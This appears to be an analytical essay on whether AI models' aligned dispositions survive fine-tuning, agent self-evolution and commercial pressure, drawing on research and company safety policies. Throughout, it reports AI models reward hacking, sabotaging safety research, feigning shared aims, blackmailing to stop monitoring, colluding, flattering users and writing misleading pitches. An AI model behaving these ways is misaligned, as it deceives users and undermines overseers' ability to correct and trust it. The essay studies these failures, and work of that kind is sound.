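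Much of the difference survived later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same data, which included more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterward, under standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The advantage also persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless data, which directly tests forgetting.

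The later training made the model pretrained on good examples slightly worse in several settings. The researchers suggest that their later safety data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic language, while the pretraining documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. This looks like slight forgetting, since the later data neither reinforced nor counteracted the dispositions those documents covered.

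Other results don't fit the idea that a model simply inherits its behaviour from pretraining. The model trained on stories of bad AI behaved better after fine-tuning than the ordinary model, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that fine-tuning discouraged. The timing of the examples also mattered. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added about ten times as many throughout. If influence depended only on the amount of data, as in Ji and colleagues' formula, the late examples should have had far less effect.

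Instilling the disposition this way modestly reduced the models' ability. Across seven tests, the models trained on good examples averaged 45% to 47%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. A commercial developer would notice a loss of that size, though Tice and colleagues think better mixtures of text could reduce it.

Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the fine-tuning did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use heavily. Korbak and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tested alignment documents added near the end of pretraining. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their work as showing that the effects often did not survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. Pretraining can evidently set a disposition deeper than a few words,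 but it is unknown how much of it would survive a leading developer's full training.

### When cheating spreads

Tice and colleagues also tried to protect models against a more severe problem called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. Their pretraining did not prevent it. Emergent misalignment can begin with an ordinary flaw in reinforcement learning. If a coding model is scored only on whether its code passes tests, it may learn to pass them without writing correct code, which is called reward hacking.

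In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Some pretended to share their trainers' aims. The scoring had rewarded only the cheating, but other dispositions deteriorated with it, much as dark wool has declined in Soay sheep because its gene lies near a harmful one. A developer who checked only for the rewarded behaviour would miss most of the damage.

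The most reliable prevention was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread into broader misbehaviour. One plausible explanation is that breaking a rule teaches a model to act as a rule-breaker in general, and cheating with permission doesn't break a rule.

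Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and by the end of training the models that had learned to cheat cheated almost every time. They then placed the models in situations where they could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or invent a violation by a human colleague. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more, but those that had permission to cheat scored about as well as models that never learned to. Training on tasks without loopholes also avoided the problem.

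The same researchers tried to inoculate a model in advance, in case a later trainer gave no such permission. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of that group getting the four highest scores would have been 1 in 126. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change them.

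Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in particular contexts. A model could then pass a developer's usual tests and still misbehave for some customers. Fixing the tasks that reward cheating avoids this risk, but developers would have to find the loopholes before the model does.

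### Agents that keep learning after release

In the cases so far, a developer or customer decided when to retrain the model. Some agents keep changing as they work, by storing memories, writing new tools or adjusting their own weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects safety. The table gives three of its experiments, all of which rewarded success at coding but not refusal.

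| What changed | Disposition measured | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusing to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9%, with a reminder to treat memories only as references |
| Division of work in a system built on Qwen2.5-72B | Refusing to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1%, with an instruction to consider safety |
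| Weights of a 7-billion-weight model that set its own coding problems | Answering safely | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75%, with a short round of safety training |

Only the last repair retrained the model for safety, and it did not fully restore the model's original level of safety. However, this model is an imperfect test of trained dispositions because it began as a pretrained model rather than a finished assistant. Agents built on models that had already been trained as assistants also became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves. After this training, one of them no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites, as it had before.

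The system in the second row shows how people can select against safety by accident. An automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to how the system handled coding tasks. In the best arrangement, the system wrote three answers independently and combined them, favouring the most detailed. This usually improves the code for ordinary requests, but it also made the code for harmful requests more harmful.

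When models updated their weights by training themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 steps. But a customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed safe for 50 rounds and then deteriorated abruptly. It had granted one customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

A memory is also much easier to undo. When Shao and colleagues gave leading models invented memories in which careless actions had earned good ratings, several behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none did. Deleting the memories should therefore restore the models' earlier behaviour, but a company would also lose whatever useful experience the agent had gained.

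The researchers also found that agents reused their own tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. They did not compare this with how the agents behaved before making tools, so the figure shows carelessness but does not show that the agents lost a disposition.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied agents in *Alignment Tipping Process* whose weights stayed fixed while a record of their past choices and rewards grew. They had first trained small Qwen3 models to use a coding tool for mathematics problems when it helped. An agent lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 units, so an agent that could solve it either way kept 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so using the tool increased the expected net reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more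 than ten percentage points.

The researchers gave the agents experience on easy problems, then tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, one trained model's use of the tool had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. The untrained model used the tool less to begin with, and its accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%. Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems and was rewarded there, but the agents carried the habit over to hard problems, where it was not sensible. Caution could erode in the same way if an agent spent months on tasks where it never proved necessary, although tool use is hardly a moral disposition.

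In another test, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding was profitable on average only if it was more likely than not to succeed. When four colluders were enough, one method of training against collusion had cut the initial rate from 77% to 57%, and another had cut it to 36%. The rates then rose over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight colluders were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a bargaining game, a trained model kept to its assigned role for six rounds, while untrained models increasingly abandoned theirs.

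In Han and colleagues' results, the trained disposition lasted where experience was consistent with it and weakened where the opposite was rewarded. This is a more specific claim than their conclusion that alignment is fragile. They did not test whether repeating the safety training would restore the disposition. Clearing the record of that experience should restore it, since the weights never changed.

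### A society of agents without people

The strongest claim about erosion concerns groups of agents that learn only from one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no such group can keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe at the same time.

Their argument is essentially a theory of forgetting. In each round, the agents produce some text and then train on it. If a share *p* of their output concerns some rare safe behaviour, the chance that it is entirely missing from a sample of *N* texts is

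(1 − *p*)^*N*

A sample of 10,000 texts has about a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in one text in 10,000. When that happens, nothing in that round's training maintains the behaviour, so it becomes rarer and the next sample is more likely to miss it. People could notice the gap and supply new examples, but an isolated society has nobody to do so.

Agents could plausibly lose rarely used dispositions this way, such as refusing an unusual kind of request, but the argument does not establish that the loss is inevitable. The mathematics shows that an isolated system cannot gain information about human values, but the system could still keep what it has. The predicted decline depends on a further assumption that a behaviour weakens whenever training omits it. An isolated society could also store an unchanged copy of its first model and use it to check the others, as Finnveden and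 colleagues propose for long-lived institutions.

Wang and colleagues use examples from Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Agents there developed an invented religion called Crustafarianism, praised a call to escape human control and joined in a discussion about destroying civilisation. These cases show that agents often go along with whatever a conversation has established. They are weak evidence of erosion, because the researchers did not measure how the same agents behaved earlier, and posting on a website does not in itself retrain a model. A few striking threads are also poor evidence of how common such behaviour is, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) alone covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days.

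The researchers' own experiment, in which agents built on Qwen3-8B developed for 20 rounds, is more informative. In one version, some agents wrote questions, others learned to answer them, and training updated their weights. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. When the researchers tried to get harmful answers from the agents with updated weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those agents also became less accurate on a test of truthfulness. The agents with memories lost their resistance to harmful requests more slowly, but their accuracy on the truthfulness test fell faster.

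The half-point rise is a real decline, but the starting point was already poor. The first version did not reward harmful or false answers, so it is one of the clearer examples of forgetting. Wang and colleagues suggest having people or a separate program check the agents' output before the agents train on it, adding new outside data, or returning the agents to an earlier version when they drift too far. They did not test whether any of these measures would restore what the agents had lost.

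## What markets reward in AI systems

Later training weakens an aligned disposition most when it rewards the opposite one. Markets can provide that reward if buyers prefer a less honest or less careful model, but buyers can also reward honesty and care. Which they reward depends largely on what they notice and on who suffers when a model misbehaves. A company that buys a coding assistant soon learns whether the code runs, but it may never learn that the assistant reported tests it had not run. A company may also profit when its sales model misleads customers.

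### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models train only on an audience's approval. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, three tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the election task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to get as many likes as possible. El and Zou always instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

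Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people using descriptions of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person compared two messages at a time, wrote down some thoughts about them, and then chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

El and Zou used two training methods, neither of which scored honesty. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two messages and was trained only on the one that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts, which could teach it what parts of a message worked.

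The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50% of its contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Behaviour checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
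| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
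| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Rejection fine-tuning produced similar results, with slightly smaller gains on average. Across both methods, misbehaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented numbers after either kind of training even though they won more likes.

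### How much the dishonesty paid

El and Zou conclude that the models became less aligned as they became more competitive. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, so they don't measure the trade-off in either one. In the run that produced that sales increase, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

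A large percentage increase can also amount to very few messages. The 14% rise means GPT-4o flagged about 27 of 1,024 pitches from the trained Llama model, compared with about 23 from the untrained one. El and Zou had GPT-4o score each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the two models had identical rates. The evidence for the rise in Qwen's invented numbers is much stronger. GPT-4o flagged about 49 posts after training, up from 17, and the count barely changed between rounds.

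The flagged messages explain little of the models' success. Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned an even chance into a certain win, they would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point rise in its win rate. By the same reasoning, invented numbers account for at most 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. A seller could therefore block the extra misleading pitches and keep nearly all the extra sales. In the formula for the odds of a disposition, this caution would have a disadvantage *c* of about 0.0064 per round of selection. If nobody selected for it, the caution would take more than 1,400 rounds to fall from 99% of the market to 1%.

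Honesty may be a bigger competitive disadvantage than this in practice, because the checks were narrow. GPT-4o counted any number in a post that wasn't in the source as disinformation. It could catch a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, but not a false claim without numbers. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, which is clearly misleading. Another praised the case's "high-quality materials", a vaguer claim that may help sales and still pass the check. With longer training, the models might also have learned more profitable lies.

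El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests and used more misleading sales claims and populist language, but the other three measures of misbehaviour fell in 7 of 12 comparisons. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.8% of its sales contests with this audience, far more than with the film characters, but its misleading claims rose by only 6%, compared with 40% for the film characters. If deception were the main reason for its success, misleading claims should have risen more where its win rate rose more.

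Simulated customers predicted real ones well in the one case that El and Zou checked. They asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products, and the trained Llama's pitch was preferred in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the trained model wrote more persuasive pitches, but not that people reward deception, since the participants could not compare the pitches with the products. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, but the experiment covers only the first sale, when dishonesty is most likely to be profitable. The experiment could become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them, because sellers would then have to write pitches for models.

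### When users' ratings shaped GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users and flatter them. This happened even though a company has many reasons to care about more than immediate approval. Nobody planned the episode as research, but it can serve as a rough natural experiment.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

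A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. As a made-up example, suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but two points lower on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal has 60%, the candid answer loses by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery even though the signal that rewards candour still has most of the weight.

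OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy and did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. The model's disposition to avoid sycophancy had therefore weakened even though OpenAI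 wanted it and had written it down.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help if people eventually tire of flattery. The episode cannot show whether they do, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI published no figures on sales or cancellations.

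A controlled experiment supports the idea that flattery wins immediate approval. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions, others to one that did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

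The participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiment, like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can miss harm that appears later. A person who loses a friend over bad advice might rate it differently a month later, or might never connect the loss with the advice. The ratings also leave out the harm to the friend, who doesn't get to rate the advice.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o affected OpenAI's decisions again in August 2025, when the company replaced it with GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon agreed to bring the model back. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.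 Some of them begged Altman to keep it, according to Fortune (2026).

GPT-4o resembles Hendrycks's example of a chatbot so charming that its users protest when its maker tries to retire it. Protests from GPT-4o's users kept it available for about six more months. They may have had a more lasting effect on its successors, since OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait that users liked thus passed to later versions through the developer's choices, whether or not those versions inherited any of GPT-4o's weights.

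The users who wanted GPT-4o back may not have wanted sycophancy. They praised its warmth and conversational style, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update. Warmth can be partly separated from flattery. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answers sounded human or machine-like, and flattery affected people's judgement in either style. A developer could therefore try to keep the friendly tone while training the model to disagree when it should. Ratings alone will not help with this, because a thumbs-up does not show whether the user liked the warmth or the flattery.

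### What developers drop when they adapt a model

On Hugging Face, the developers who adapt a model decide what its descendants keep. Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models from labels in which developers name the model they started from. They also collected the developers' documentation. To measure resemblance, they compared the words in two models' labels, giving rare words more weight. They compared only fine-tuned models, because a merged model has more than one parent and compressed copies seldom have descendants.

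A difference in generations usually reduced the resemblance between models more than distance in the tree did. Laufer and colleagues inferred that many branches change in the same direction, and licences are a clear example. Licences differed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. The researchers then looked for an order in which licences tend to replace one another. The best order fitted 84% of the changes, while no order would fit much more than half if the changes had no direction.

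Licences mostly became less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bars certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives the model or a derivative. When a descendant's licence differed from the original, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some of these changes may violate the original licence. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action, though some developers may have picked a familiar licence without reading the old one.

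A derivative model's documentation was also about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Carefully documenting a model's risks takes the developer time, but much of the benefit goes to strangers who later use the model. Use restrictions similarly bind the developer but mainly protect other people.

These trends concern descriptions of models, not their behaviour, and most developers on Hugging Face are not selling anything. Changes to the site's forms also affect what developers report. Still, the data show that safeguards can disappear from many branches when keeping them takes effort and few people check.

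### When harm costs money

Buyers pay for good behaviour when they bear the losses from bad behaviour themselves. A business is more likely to bear them than someone who uses a chatbot for companionship. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds earned good ratings from customers, but the business paid for the refunds and would have preferred a stricter agent. For the same reason, businesses would probably pay more for an agent that reports its failures.

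Suppose one agent falsely reports success in 2% of tasks and another in 1%, and each false report costs the buyer $50. The more honest agent is worth 50 cents more per task. At 100,000 tasks a month, that is $50,000, a strong incentive for the buyer to choose that agent and for the developer to build it. But the buyer would need to check about 2,300 tasks from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. A large bank can do that, while a small shop will probably rely on reputation or price. No public sales figures seem to separate what businesses pay for reliability from what they pay for ability, so it is unclear how strong this incentive is in practice.

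Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm that buyers would not punish. The best-known case is Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), several families sued the company, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and, in its statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

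Character.AI was losing money even apart from its legal problems, so its bankruptcy does not by itself show that the market punished an unsafe product. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without those problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs. Ruwitch (2026), in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*, also mentions the loss of top talent.

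The product also survived the bankruptcy. In December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models, and that the service would continue. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors, who had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, lost a great deal, but the model lineage can survive under an owner that paid little for it. Whether the models' dispositions improve depends on what the new owner wants and what regulators demand.

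Financial trouble had already led Character.AI to stop developing its own models from scratch and fine-tune openly available ones instead. Such a switch can discard whatever safety training the old models had, and a company short of money has less to spend on repeating it.

Lawsuits are a stronger incentive for a company with more to lose. A start-up can't pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs its investors nothing extra. A large, profitable developer could have to pay in full, and bad publicity could hurt sales of its other products. But lawsuits are slow, and the victim has to trace the harm to a particular model. The parents of a child who used one chatbot every day may be able to do that, but voters misled by thousands of small exaggerations in campaign messages almost certainly can't.

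### Do newer models score better?

Boudry and others think successive models are behaving better, not worse as we would expect if competition were quickly eroding aligned dispositions. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that models have scored higher on alignment tests over time because the pressure to release them has also created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. A company can't sell a model that embarrasses its customers, so it has to learn to control its models.

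The programming study by Ozer and colleagues supports the trend, since later versions in most of the six families cheated less. It tested every version on the same tasks, which is an advantage over the scores that developers publish. But it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which annoys paying customers. Buyers' complaints could explain the improvement, so the study gives little reason to expect progress on misbehaviour that nobody complains about.

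Developers also improve most on what they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI's behavioural tests looked good while its model was becoming more sycophantic, because none of them was designed to detect sycophancy. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in every case, but the models' responses contradicted that judgment 51% of the time. Evidently, the models were still often sycophantic after years of rising scores on other tests. This test was imperfect too, because Reddit users hear only one side of a quarrel and can misjudge it.

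Scores can also rise because developers train on questions that resemble public tests, or because a capable model recognises that it is being evaluated. Rising scores are good evidence against a rapid, general collapse of aligned dispositions, but weak evidence about dispositions that no one tests. They also don't show how much of the rise is due to the market rather than to developers' own wish to build safe models.

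### What buyers see and who bears the harm

The commercial value of a disposition depends on whether buyers notice it, whether they like it and whether they would suffer without it. The table applies these questions to several dispositions. The last column is a judgement about the usual case, leaving aside the effects of law and company policy.

| Disposition | Do buyers notice it? | Who suffers without it? | Likely effect of buyers' choices |
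|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Quickly | The buyer | Strengthens it |
| Telling users when they are wrong | Yes, and many dislike it | The user and people close to them | Weakens it, at least in the short term |
| Admitting that a task has failed | Only if they check | The buyer | Strengthens it among buyers who check |
| Honesty towards a business's customers | The business can, but its customers often can't | The customers | Weakens it slightly, unless the deceived complain or sue |
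| Refusing to help with serious crimes | Rarely, because few of them ask | Strangers | Little, unless the model also refuses harmless requests |
| Accepting correction | Rarely, until something goes wrong | The buyer and possibly many others | Little |

A disposition can move from one row of the table to another without any change in the model. If an independent tester publishes how often each agent hides its failures, buyers can use that information to choose an agent without checking for themselves. If courts hold a shop responsible for what its sales model says, the shop has to pay for the harm to its customers, as airlines have long had to do.

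Refusals are harder for the market to protect, because buyers mainly notice the unwanted ones. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects and gets a lecture may switch to another product, but someone who never asks how to make a nerve agent won't learn whether the model would have refused. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". A developer that can do this precisely can keep refusing dangerous requests and lose only the few customers who want help with them. But if careless retraining also weakens the necessary refusals, satisfied customers will not report the loss.

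These dispositions depend more on what the developer requires before release than on what buyers prefer. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that its mandatory safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. The company therefore selected strongly for refusing dangerous requests, whose absence few customers would have minded, and much less strongly for candour, which many customers rated down. After rolling back the update, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when users liked the new model.

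## Whether developers, buyers and governments keep selecting for safety

OpenAI has promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a release. That promise maintains honesty in later models only as long as the company keeps it, which becomes harder if less careful rivals win its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for that situation.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

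OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Models that reach the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

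OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if another leading developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

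These conditions rule out a simple downward spiral. Two companies that both followed the rule could not keep undercutting each other on safety, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But a careless developer with no such rule could pull the rest down almost to its own level of caution. Small exceptions can also add up. If five companies each raise the risk by 2%, an amount each considers negligible, together they raise it by about 10%.

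Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Fortune (2025) reports. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the whole framework, that "Reality does not grade on a curve." Applied to this clause, the objection is that a model that helps someone release a pathogen does the same harm however careless other developers are. That is true, but OpenAI's argument concerns how much harm its safeguards could still prevent. A refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm if a terrorist can get the same help from another model, but it still prevents some, since not every would-be attacker will find the other model or know how to use it.

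From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

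Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk is high. Such ambiguous results do little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Some protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

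The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will also try to match it, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

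| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Safeguards required at each threshold | The company's own plans, without a promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone |
| What changes the default | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals are demonstrably careful |
| Effect | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Anthropic has to meet a higher standard, and delay if necessary |
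| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | The requirements stay in force | These commitments to delay do not apply |

Companies often know little about each other's safeguards, so the last row may matter most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. If five rivals each had an independent 90% chance of demonstrating that they were careful, the chance that all five would do so is only about 59% (0.9⁵). On paper, OpenAI's rule is therefore more durable. But Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do, including those against helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

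Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as dropping a pledge. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision accepts that Anthropic had made it easy to think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", but says the old requirements distorted its safety work and welcomes their end. One commenter on the LessWrong version cites an earlier promise to delay development "if needed", and finds it strange to read an unstated exception for rivals into those words.

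Whatever the old wording meant, Anthropic was able to change it once it expected the promise to become a burden. Its board must approve changes in consultation with a trust meant to represent the public benefit, and the company must publish them. Outsiders can therefore see the company loosen a promise, but they can't prevent it.

### Caution in practice

Both companies nonetheless slowed down in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic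 Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

These delays are evidence against Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves developers almost no choice. But leading companies with plenty of money can most easily wait. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. A company as short of money as Character.AI could hardly afford a month's delay.

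Each company can also end its own pause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but will take its other proposed steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. On this reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. If so, investors have a reason to oppose a long pause on this work, which could take selection out of human control.

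The people who judge safety within a company can lose influence too, even if its written rules stay the same. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The rules are changing as well. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement learning run continues, but the company was still working on a framework to make this a settled practice.

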